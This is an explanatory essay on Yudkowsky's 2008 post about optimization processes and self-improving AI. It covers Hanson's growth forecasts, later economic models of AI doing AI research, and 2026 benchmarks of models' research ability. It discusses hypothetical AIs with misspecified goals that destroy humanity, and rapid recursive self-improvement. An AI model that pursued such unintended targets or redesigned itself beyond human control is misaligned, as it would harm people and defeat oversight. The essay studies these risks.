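# Yudkowsky's "Optimization and the Singularity" (2008): Self-Improving AI and the Choice of Its Target

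## What an optimization process is, and why its target is a separate question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published the essay "Optimization and the Singularity" on 23 June 2008. It appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, early in their dispute over how fast machine intelligence might grow. Later collections use the title *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by an AI that improves its own design.

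In the essay, Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human intelligence as two examples of an optimization process and asks how the speed and structure of such a process would change if it could redesign itself. He says almost nothing there about what a self-redesigning AI would aim at. He argues for choosing that aim carefully in other writings, both earlier and later, that also rely on the concept of an optimization process.

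### Improbable outcomes

An optimization process, in Yudkowsky's sense, is anything that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering and would hardly ever arise by chance. A preference ordering is a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better, and the few high-ranking outcomes are the process's target. For an owner who wants to travel, a car is one such outcome. If its parts or atoms were rearranged at random, the result would almost certainly not be a vehicle of any kind, and it would be even less likely to serve the owner as well as the original car. The process may search through possible designs, as in invention, or through possible futures, as in planning.

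"By chance" here means by a random draw from everything that could have happened. A car is very unlikely to arise that way, but it is unsurprising once a car factory exists. In *Optimization*, a September 2008 post, Yudkowsky uses this distinction to answer the creationist argument that a shaken box of atoms would never yield a rabbit. The creationists are right about the box, but they leave out natural selection, which keeps useful mutations and, over a few billion years, accumulates enough of them to produce a rabbit.

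The definition does not require a mind. Natural selection has no plans, but it produces efficient replicators, from which an observer can infer an ordering. Human preferences are more complex. Yudkowsky grants that neither evolution nor any human being has fully consistent preferences, and he offers the concept as an approximation that can apply to a process even if it optimizes imperfectly. The approximation can fail, as when one gene variant displaces a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. No ranking fits this cycle, and Yudkowsky does not count it as optimization.

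### The measure in bits

*Optimization* and its successor of October 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power*, turn the idea into a number. Count all the possible outcomes. Then count those that rank at least as high as the outcome the process actually reached, and divide the first count by the second. The base-two logarithm of the result is the process's optimization power in bits:

optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

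If the outcomes form a continuum or carry unequal weights, their total weight replaces the count. Each additional bit halves the size of the target, so a process with 20 bits of optimization power can hit a target of about one in a million. The logarithm keeps the figures manageable when the odds are very small. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match a Shakespeare play.

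The same physical outcome can get different optimization scores under different rankings. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted possible outcomes, and a process reaches the one that comes first in its own ordering. Only that outcome ranks at least as high, so the process scores log₂ (1,024 ÷ 1), or 10 bits. If people rank the same outcome 512th by their own preferences, the score under their ranking is log₂ (1,024 ÷ 512), or 1 bit, and a random draw would have served them at least as well half the time. If they rank it last, the score is zero.

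Yudkowsky therefore concludes in *Optimization* that powerful optimization processes need not share a preference ordering, and that some possible minds would steer the future toward outcomes that are not good. An observer can detect a process's power without knowing its target. If explorers found alien machinery wired with flexible superconducting cables, they could recognize an excellent solution to the problem of moving electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

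The arithmetic shows only that power and target are independent by definition, so a high score on one ordering implies nothing about the score on another. It does not show that every combination of the two is equally easy to build, and only experiments can determine whether developers can install a chosen target in a trained model.

### Three cases and a discarded design

Yudkowsky reached the idea of an optimization process by comparing examples rather than starting from the mathematics. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (September 2008), he was writing in 2002 about how evolution had produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites because evolution works by blind trial and intelligence by foresight. A third example came from a science-fiction story he never finished, whose plot needed a physical effect that was neither evolved nor intelligent but narrowly constrained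 what could happen. This led him to look for what all three had in common, and he concluded that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of possibilities.

He had already described a device of this sort, the Outcome Pump, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the specified outcome is heads, a coin connected to the pump lands heads. The pump has no understanding or desires. In the story, a person in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, sets the pump to favor futures in which the mother is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If explosions are ruled out, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her alive and well but had specified only her distance from the building's center.

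In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky wrote that the story is about how much information it takes to specify human values, and so about what a builder must get a superintelligence to want. Some readers had taken it as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand those values. He rejected that reading, saying the story is not about what a superintelligence could understand or predict.

The new concept also ended a plan Yudkowsky had made in 1997. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs his reasoning. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than another, so that possibility cancels out of any calculation and one may act as if life has a meaning. Humans have argued about the question for millennia without result, so he concluded that they should build a superintelligence to answer it. The plan set no target for the superintelligence and assumed that a mind that worked out what it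 should do would necessarily do it.

A mailing-list message from the same period, *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999), suggests what designs he had in mind, though it does not mention the 1997 plan. In it, he compared an AI with a built-in goal of maximizing joy to one whose goals were all provisional, each resting on a chain of reasons. He expected the second AI to fare better in a redesign of its own goal system, since it could rebuild its goals from those reasons.

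He gave the plan up slowly. By 2001 he was working on how to give an AI a morality, but only as a contingency in case life turned out to be meaningless, and *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* records that even in 2002 he thought the old plan might have worked. Once he looked at the 1997 design as an optimization process, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He does not spell out why, but an AI that is meant to serve a final goal and never finds one always has a reason to gather resources but none to use them.

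Yudkowsky had called a benevolent AI "Friendly" since at least *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), but in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be the more accurate name. The later paper also proposes a target for the AI, which is to act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, but only where those extrapolated wishes agree. In the paper's small-scale example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but not get him what he wanted. Extrapolation over a whole species is far less certain, so the proposal requires more agreement before the AI steers toward a specific future than before it rules one out.

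Simpler targets fail in ways similar to the burning building example. An AI built around a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger numerical representations of reward, and one trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky ranked choosing a target midway in theoretical difficulty, below designing a framework in which pursuing a fixed target does not wipe out humanity by default.

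### Objections to the concept

Hanson, in a comment on *Optimization*, observed that without some limit on which preferences to consider, one could explain any behavior as the optimization of something. In the example of the 1,024 outcomes, one could take whichever outcome occurred and write an ordering that puts it first, and the process would score 10 bits. Yudkowsky answered with a test of predictive compression. It makes sense to treat a system as an optimizer only if stating its preferences and its power shortens the total description of what it goes on to do. Stating which of 1,024 outcomes ranks first takes 10 bits, exactly what the statement saves when that outcome occurs once, so the invented ordering does not shorten the description. If the system keeps reaching the same outcome, the statement saves more bits than it takes.

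There must also be no simpler account that does as well. We can describe a coin that always lands heads without saying that it wants to land heads. Deep Blue, the chess computer, is different because an opponent can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. This reply deals with Hanson's worry, but it makes whether something counts as an optimizer depend in part on the observer, which *Measuring Optimization Power* openly accepts. A sufficiently powerful mind, for example, could model human brains as machinery without needing to refer to human goals.

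A commenter on the October post found a different fault. The score measures how likely a result at least this good would be without an optimizer, but not how likely the result would be with one. If any optimizer in the situation would have exerted at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was present, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 draws. The commenter is right, so a good score by itself cannot show that an optimizer was present.

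Exhaustive search tries every possibility, so it eventually finds the best one and earns the highest score available if time and computing power are ignored. *Optimization* already contains Yudkowsky's remedy, which is to divide optimization power by the resources used. On this view, intelligence is efficient optimization. He calls evolution stupid by human standards, although humans cannot yet build a butterfly, because evolution uses a whole ecosystem and vast stretches of time to do what engineers do with far less.

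The argument resumed in 2012 under the post *How to measure optimisation power*. One participant held that the original score already accounts for resources, provided it is applied to a complete system in its surroundings. On this view, an AI that will be destroyed within a year and spends that year on exhaustive search achieves nothing, so it scores zero. This approach can score a particular machine with a particular deadline, but not an algorithm in general. Another participant illustrated the problem with two puzzles: finding the number that brings a given sum to a required total, and finding the true-or-false values that make a complicated logical formula true. The puzzles can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. Solving either one then earns the same number of bits, even though the first takes only subtraction and the second is a classic hard search problem.

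A commenter called Roko objected under *My Naturalistic Awakening* that not every mind is a utility maximizer. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and a maximizer picks the action with the highest expected number. Roko's counterexample was a program that switches a toy universe endlessly between two states, A and B, and so cannot be maximizing the value of either. Another commenter replied that the program perfectly maximizes a function that values the alternation. Roko answered that if whole histories can have value, every possible agent is a maximizer, and calling something a maximizer is uninformative. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point about minds. He did not regard humans as expected utility maximizers, and he agreed that not all minds are good optimizers, but he held that the insight was still valid. The definition of an optimization process supports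 him, because it requires only that outcomes reliably rank high in some ordering, which is a weaker condition than maximizing a utility function.

Roko also objected that a car designer can describe the desired car in advance, whereas a growing intelligence may replace the concepts in which it first described its goal. Yudkowsky replied that new knowledge mostly provides new ways to achieve old goals, as when people drill for geothermal energy to light homes that candles used to light. But he made an exception for final values that might have to be restated in new concepts. The exception matters more for the target than for power, because a process could keep achieving outcomes that rank high in its preference ordering even after that ordering had shifted away from the one its builders meant.

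### Repairs to the measure

Later writers have mostly tried to fix the measure's baseline and its failure to reflect how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of possible outcomes with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Two bits then mean that the default chance of doing this well was one in four. This makes the measure depend on circumstances. One commenter noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, a difference that a plain count of possible worlds doesn't capture. The same commenter thought that finding the right default was the entire problem, which the post does not solve.

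It is harder to make a measure of optimization reflect how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes should arguably score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. MacDermott tried measuring each outcome's utility from the worst case, then scoring an outcome by the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. But adding an imaginary catastrophe with no chance of happening can ruin that score by lowering the worst case.

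The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), sets six formal conditions for a measure of optimization, including that the score be zero when expected utility has not changed and that it rise whenever expected utility rises. It then proves that any measure meeting all six is just expected utility in some choice of units. Yudkowsky's measure meets three. One of its failures appears in the earlier example, where a purely random draw from the 1,024 outcomes scores about 1.4 bits on average even though no optimization has taken place.

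Scott Garrabrant's proposal, described in the same post, drops the condition that the score of an uncertain result be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. It measures optimization by the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well in expectation. A process certain to reach its first choice among the 1,024 still gets 10 bits. Its score by the human ordering, however, falls from one bit to almost zero if the ranks are evenly spaced in value, because 512th place is only slightly better than the average draw.

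*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts a framework from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behavior. It proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness and gives algorithms for computing it. The measure works with either a known utility function or a set of candidates. Like the earlier proposals, it scores a system against a goal regardless of whether the goal is good.

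## The post's argument, step by step

### Hanson's forecast

Yudkowsky wrote the post in response to a forecast Hanson had drawn from economic history. Hanson presented the forecast in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), which describes the past as a few long eras of steady growth separated by short, sharp transitions. During some two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years. By Hanson's count, farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about another 60-fold.

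If the next transition followed the same pattern, he wrote, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so his range is shorter than his round numbers imply.) He cautioned that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the ones we see.

Hanson thought the most likely cause was whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to behave like the original. Cheap copies of such a model would end the economy's shortage of skilled labor. His forecast, published in IEEE Spectrum, required machines only to match people at most of the important mental tasks, not to become more intelligent.

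Yudkowsky's reply centers on machines that improve their own design. He called it a "down payment" on his views, written when he was busy and about to catch a plane, and before he had properly explained what an optimization process was. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted it with Hanson's response from the same day. Yudkowsky said that Hanson looked at populations and the use of resources, while he himself looked at the production of improbable patterns.

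### Optimizers and what they produce

Yudkowsky first separates the object level (the things being optimized) from the meta level (the process that optimizes them). Before humans, the object level contained dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, and the meta level contained natural selection. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the process of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it. Yudkowsky finds this unsurprising because natural selection began by accident, with nothing to refine it beforehand, whereas selection has been refining the cat's ancestors for billions of years. He finds it remarkable that evolution works at all.

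Brains optimize too, but for most of their history they changed the world much less than evolution did. One reason is that they lacked generality. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither animal worked out its own method or could learn the other's. Another is that what brains achieved didn't accumulate, since whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies.

Human brains overcame both limits. People make an enormous range of things, and language and writing let each generation build on the last. People also work much faster than evolution. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. Yudkowsky attributes this difference to the fact that natural selection improved the human brain over millions of years, while no comparable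 process ever improved natural selection itself.

### The protected level

Evolution builds on its own products, since each adaptation makes others possible. But the genes that selection favors hardly ever change how selection works. Yudkowsky compares natural selection to a protected interpreter, a program that runs other programs but doesn't let them rewrite it.

Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions. Cells, DNA and sexual recombination changed the process of selection itself. He regards these as simple ideas that a good programmer would have in the first ten minutes of designing a system: bundling genes together, storing information apart from the moving machinery, and shuffling groups of genes at random. Yet biologists organize the history of life around them. He concludes that even a small improvement to the meta level can have very large effects, at least when the original process is as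 inefficient as natural selection was.

Yudkowsky finds the same structure in human history. Writing and science changed how people think and sped up later progress, but they left the brain almost as it was when people invented agriculture. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it. A few genetic quirks separated Einstein from other people, and a century of self-help books has not taught others to match him. Yudkowsky adds that telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment would achieve nothing. The advice helps humans only because their brains already supply most of the abilities needed to use it.

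Yudkowsky argues that optimizers have so far worked at a nearly constant rate, but their output has still accelerated because one invention makes others easier. He compares this to a jumper crossing a sea from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper reaches better and better islands, though its jumping ability stays the same.

An AI able to redesign itself down to its machine code could optimize every part of itself that does optimizing. Something would still be fixed, at first the machine code and later the laws of physics, but these do no optimizing. In humans, the brain is fixed, and it does a great deal of optimizing. Yudkowsky considers such an AI a break with everything since the first replicator.

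Yudkowsky argues that an AI's self-improvement would speed up only if the AI understood its own code and design and could change them in ways that made it better at making further changes. A weak program able to edit itself would make no progress, like a chimpanzee asked to rewrite its own brain. The post does not estimate how hard it would be to build an AI that meets this condition.

### Two graphs

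Hanson's method amounts to plotting output against time and extending the curve. Yudkowsky replies that the right graph instead plots the optimized product that comes out against the optimization power that goes in.

A factory example shows why the difference matters. If the workforce never changes, hours are a good stand-in for labor, and a chart of output by the hour will predict next week's output. If the factory makes robots and puts each one to work on the line, an hour next week contains more labor than an hour today, so the old chart underestimates output even if each unit of labor yields the same as before. Yudkowsky thinks time has been a usable stand-in for optimization power within each past epoch because the protected level hardly changed. A self-improving AI would feed its product back into its optimization power, which he describes as folding the graph in on itself.

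A simple example, which is not from the post, illustrates what the feedback can and cannot do. Suppose an AI makes ten improvements to itself, one after another. It starts out doing one unit of work per unit of time, and the first improvement takes one unit of work. The table gives the total time for all ten improvements.

| Work needed for each further improvement | Power stays constant | Power doubles with each improvement |
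|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 | about 2 |
| Doubles | 1,023 | 10 |
| Triples | 29,524 | about 113 |

Feedback shortens the total time in every row, but improvements come faster and faster only in the first. In that row, all the improvements after the tenth, however many there were, would together take less than a five-hundredth of a time unit, a pace no physical machine could keep up. Progress is steady in the second row and slows in the third, where the tenth improvement alone takes about 38 time units, even though the AI is by then 512 times as powerful as when it started.

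The argument therefore depends on the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much power each improvement adds compared with how much harder the next one is. Yudkowsky made this the central issue of his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but the 2008 post gives it only one short paragraph. There he imagines an objector asking what would happen if linear improvement required exponentially more rewriting. In the illustration, if each improvement added one unit of power while the work doubled each time, the ten improvements would take about 119 time units. He answers that human evolution showed no such slowdown. This assumes that selection pressure on human ancestors was roughly constant.

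### How much the argument claims

Yudkowsky accepts Hanson's kind of extrapolation where the protected level changes only a little. For example, he could well believe that a series of drugs, each raising intelligence by 5 IQ points, would shorten the economy's doubling time from 15 years to about 7, because the structure of optimization would be much as before. He rejects forecasting a doubling time of one month for the next big innovation regardless of whether that is the drugs or a self-improving superintelligence, because one month seemed to him far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the AI.

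Hanson answered that he had not made that claim. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he meant his estimate to be unconditional, a best guess for someone who does not know which innovation comes next, and he did not think every innovation would bring the same growth rate. He also pointed out that neither of them had said full AI would be the next innovation, so their estimates might not conflict. This is a good defense of the forecast as a starting point, but it gives no reason to keep the same figure once one knows that the innovation is an AI that can redesign itself.

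Yudkowsky says that a self-improving AI would not be bound to one-month doubling times, but he does not estimate a doubling time himself. The AI he imagines also thinks millions of times faster than a person and has molecular nanotechnology, in the form of tiny factories that can copy themselves. These are further assumptions that do not follow from the absence of a protected level, and they could make growth fast even if self-improvement yielded little.

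Yudkowsky calls his method "mere analogic reasoning", good for qualitative predictions at best, and says he chose his analogies based on other beliefs he had not yet posted. The argument gives readers who do not share those beliefs a reason to distrust the old growth curve, but no new curve to replace it. It fits an AI whose progress slows, as in the last row of the table, as well as one whose progress explodes.

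### Readers' objections

One reader objected that algorithms have limits. A crude method of sorting a thousand items takes about a million steps and a good one takes about ten thousand, but with any method the number of steps grows with the length of the list. Each improvement brings a process nearer to the best possible one and leaves less to gain. The reader anticipated the reply that human brains are still very far from the best possible, and argued that computers already make up for much of what brains do badly. The objection shows that self-improvement must end somewhere, but not that the end is near, and the reader granted that many orders of magnitude might remain.

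Another reader doubted that natural selection is simpler than a cat, because an animal's survival depends on its whole environment, including every other species, and that environment is more complicated than any one creature. The reader pointed to computer simulations of evolution such as Tierra, which use variation and selection in simple environments and soon stop producing much of interest. If the reader is right, some of what Yudkowsky credits to the optimizing process is due to the environment it works in. An AI might then need a rich environment to learn from as well as access to its own code.

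The same reader challenged the idea that the brain is protected, since brains rewire themselves as they learn. Blind people who read Braille use their visual cortex for it, and taxi drivers have an enlarged part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. When the point came up again later in 2008, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant constant learning algorithms, such as a fixed rule for rewiring in response to reward, not constant connections. His critic answered that nobody knew whether the brain's learning algorithms are constant, and that evolution optimizes even though its methods of inheritance have changed. Yudkowsky's reply clarifies the claim, but he would still need evidence from neuroscience to establish it.

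A commenter also asked why evolution has so seldom improved its own methods. Perhaps it is hard to evolve a system whose foundations evolution can change, or perhaps such changes bring little advantage and mostly break things. The second possibility is awkward for Yudkowsky, because an AI's changes to itself might break things too. He later gave a partial answer in reply to a reader who expected an AI operating on itself to leave a trail of dead AIs. He replied that an AI that understood its own algorithms would not make random changes, as evolution does, but conceded that one without that understanding would probably stay inert.

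One commenter asked what "self-improving" means for a computer program and hoped for formal notation to make the discussion read less like science fiction. Another replied that anyone who could define intelligence and self-improvement exactly would already be well on the way to building an AI. Yudkowsky's posts that autumn measured optimization power in bits but did not define self-improvement with similar precision.

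The post also does not argue for any particular target. Yudkowsky remarks only that a self-improving AI would not have to cooperate with large societies of equals whose goals differ from its own, and he sets that aside as a separate topic. A commenter complained that readers could gather that a Friendly AI must optimize something, but not what. According to the commenter, one first had to understand recursive self-improvement, which was supposedly too dangerous to discuss.

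In the comments, a reader asked Yudkowsky to suppose that someone built an AI without Friendliness, that no great harm followed, and that Hanson's doubling time proved right. Would he then admit that Hanson had the better argument, or call him lucky? Yudkowsky replied that he thought this so improbable that it would mean he had been stupid. The post doesn't support that much confidence about harm, because how fast an AI improves doesn't determine what it improves toward.

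### The later versions

When the essay appeared in the debate book in 2013, "Intelligence Explosion" had replaced "Singularity" in its title. Rob Bensinger writes in *Minds*, his introduction to the part of a later collection that contains the essay, that Yudkowsky came to favor "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's phrase, because it set his views apart from other predictions, such as Ray Kurzweil's thesis of exponential technological progress. The debate book otherwise makes only small changes to the wording, and it keeps the remarks to Hanson and the references to drugs and doubling times.

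That later collection is *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), an edited book of the blog posts that readers call the Sequences. Its shorter version omits the opening apology to Hanson and the passage on their clash of intuitions, and it ends at the sentence about the wrong graph. The cuts remove the one-month forecast that Yudkowsky was disputing and the drug example, the one case where he was willing to extrapolate. They also remove his remark about societies with different goal systems, the closest the original came to discussing an AI's target.

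The essay's placement in the book makes up for this. It is number 145 in the numbering that *Rationality Reading Group* follows, and the third of ten pieces in a part called "Fragile Purposes". Bensinger describes that part as moving from human thought and evolution to minds and goal-directed systems in general. The next essay, "Ghosts in the Machine", warns that a programmer cannot simply tell an AI what to do, because the program contains no one who already understands the instructions. Later essays distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means, and retell the problem of the Outcome Pump. Someone reading the part in order therefore reads about an optimizer that can rebuild itself and, soon afterward, several reasons its goals would be hard to specify. Those reasons come from the neighboring essays and would also apply to a powerful AI that improved slowly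 or never redesigned itself.

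## Later growth models and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

### From optimization power to returns

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the post's vocabulary in a survey paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Like Yudkowsky, they defined intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used. This definition compares machines as they are, but it doesn't measure how much a machine would gain by applying its intelligence to its own design. Yudkowsky made that the main question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and called it the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

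He illustrates such returns with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them k would have been below one. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. How fast a process grows therefore depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as how large they are.

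Yudkowsky then uses k as a metaphor to sort people's expectations about self-improving AI. People who put it below one expect a "fizzle", because many problems demand exponentially more computing for each further step in performance. Under that rule, an AI that invests w units of work in itself gets back about log w. With a base-two logarithm, investing 1,024 units returns 10, and investing those 10 as well raises the return only to 10.014. People who put k slightly above one expect AI to speed up a world economy that already grows exponentially, a view Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson. Yudkowsky puts k well above one. He argues that human ancestors did not need ten times as long for each further step in brainpower, and that an AI, unlike people, could use its gains to make its brain larger or faster.

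Yudkowsky puts no number on k. Fermi could predict when the pile would sustain itself because he understood neutrons and uranium, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly as well. He proposes that each side write down its return curve and name the historical facts that would refute it. This proposal goes well beyond the 2008 post, but it is a research plan that leaves the measuring to others.

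### Harder ideas and the precedent of evolution

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. Intelligence that doubled every two years would still need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth, and they need it to last. Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that, when extrapolated, gave an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

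Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips doubled in capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because firms put much more labor and capital into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. He thinks that anyone who expects AI research to escape this pattern should provide strong evidence.

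The chip figures also support the best reply to Thorstad. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings of capacity, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of capacity. Society had to find the extra researchers elsewhere, because faster chips did not design chips themselves. If they had, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the ideas got harder. Thorstad allows for this in a footnote, saying that his claim concerns the yield of a fixed amount of research, not how much research AI might supply. He can still object that capacity isn't intelligence. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies a quantity by about 33 million, and he asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for AI to have become that much more intelligent.

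In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) disputes a different premise of the argument. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities, which people often predict by analogy with the leap humans made. Pope explains the human leap by culture. A brain makes perhaps 1.2 billion small updates in twenty years of learning, and in other animals the result is lost at death. Once people could pass on even one part in ten thousand of what they had learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers put most of their computing into a single large training run, rather than repeatedly running billions of steps of learning, deleting the learner and making one small change to its design. Pope therefore sees no comparable amount of wasted learning that an AI could start to use.

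Yudkowsky had noted in the post that whatever a cat learns dies with the cat, so he and Pope agree on part of the cause. But Yudkowsky answered the objection about diminishing returns by saying that human evolution showed no slowdown, and Pope's account weakens that answer. If culture produced most of the gain, human history is weak evidence about the returns to a better brain design. A defender could cite the post's example of a chimpanzee that could not use the advice to experiment, and argue that culture accumulates only in brains good enough to carry it. If so, brain design deserves some of the credit, but the argument doesn't show how much.

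Pope concedes that AI systems doing AI research could bring a fast takeoff, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. He expects a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans, and more opportunity to experiment along the way. His criticism does not refute the argument from the protected level, because that argument depends on what an AI can change about itself rather than on any particular account of human prehistory.

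### Models of AI that does AI research

Economists have since put the question into equations. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones, which in its usual form reads:

yearly improvement = L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and L is research labor. The exponent φ measures how much existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If L stays fixed, A's percentage growth rate rises only if φ is above one. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms also find it too low for that.

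If AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A and the right-hand side becomes A^(λ+φ). The sum of the exponents then has to exceed one, which is a much easier condition. For the chip figures above, φ is about 0.8 if doubling the researchers doubles the pace (λ = 1). That is too low with human researchers alone, but when AI supplies the labor, the sum is 1.8. This is the post's argument in algebraic form, with a fixed L as the protected level and an L that grows with A as the graph folded in on itself.

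Actual AI labs fall between the two cases. Cunningham and colleagues, as summarized in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), conclude that progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, raises research effort by about 17 percent (0.154 in logarithms). They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent, based on speedups that labs have reported. On that estimate, AI speeds up its own development but does not yet drive an acceleration by itself.

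Computing power and the remaining human work can both hold the process back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) limits research capacity, even with unlimited computing, to L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is human labor, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is one half, an AI that can do 90 percent of the tasks raises research capacity at most 100-fold, and one that can do 99 percent raises it at most 10,000-fold. Greater capability raises this limit, but efficiency gains are needed to run more AI researchers on the same chips. In the model, any lasting acceleration therefore depends on efficiency gains, and a very clever AI that was expensive to run would not set off an explosion. This makes the post's assumption that its AI would think millions of times faster than a person more important.

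### How well AI chooses experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn tried to directly measure one factor in these growth models, how good AI is at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They built eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each task, the AI being tested describes experiments, and a separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and carries them out. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt at each task was the benchmark.

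The main score compares the computing time a model and an expert need to reach the same result. A model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the score of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

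The same models, however, doubled only every 14.6 months when judged by the quality of their final results, with no sign of acceleration. The figures are compatible. If an expert's results improve quickly and then level off, a slightly better model will pass the expert's final score far sooner, so a modest gain in quality will look like a large saving in time. A lab short of computing power would value that saving, but its results would still level off.

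An AI labeled 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a newly invented component. Most submissions tuned a known method or combined several. The experts invented nothing either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four tasks, because real research rarely has a clear score, and the two models they tried lost at least half their efficiency. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

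They then added their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which had left out the benefit of choosing experiments well. With this addition, progress in a fully automated lab would sustain itself across most of the range of returns that Cunningham and colleagues think plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. The chance that better research taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent when they used their result in a separate forecast, the AI Futures Model. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, because their tasks used one chip, while labs run many large experiments in parallel. The large changes also show how little the older evidence constrained the forecasts.

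### Where models fall short in research

TasteVal supplies each model's problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to choosing a problem, by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 matched the preferences of experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The estimated agreement among the researchers was 77 percent.

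In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, gave six models tasks from the group's own work. Graders checked each output against a list of requirements, and a full score meant that Epoch could hand the task over. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index, met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters for self-improvement because a system has to recognize better results to select for them.

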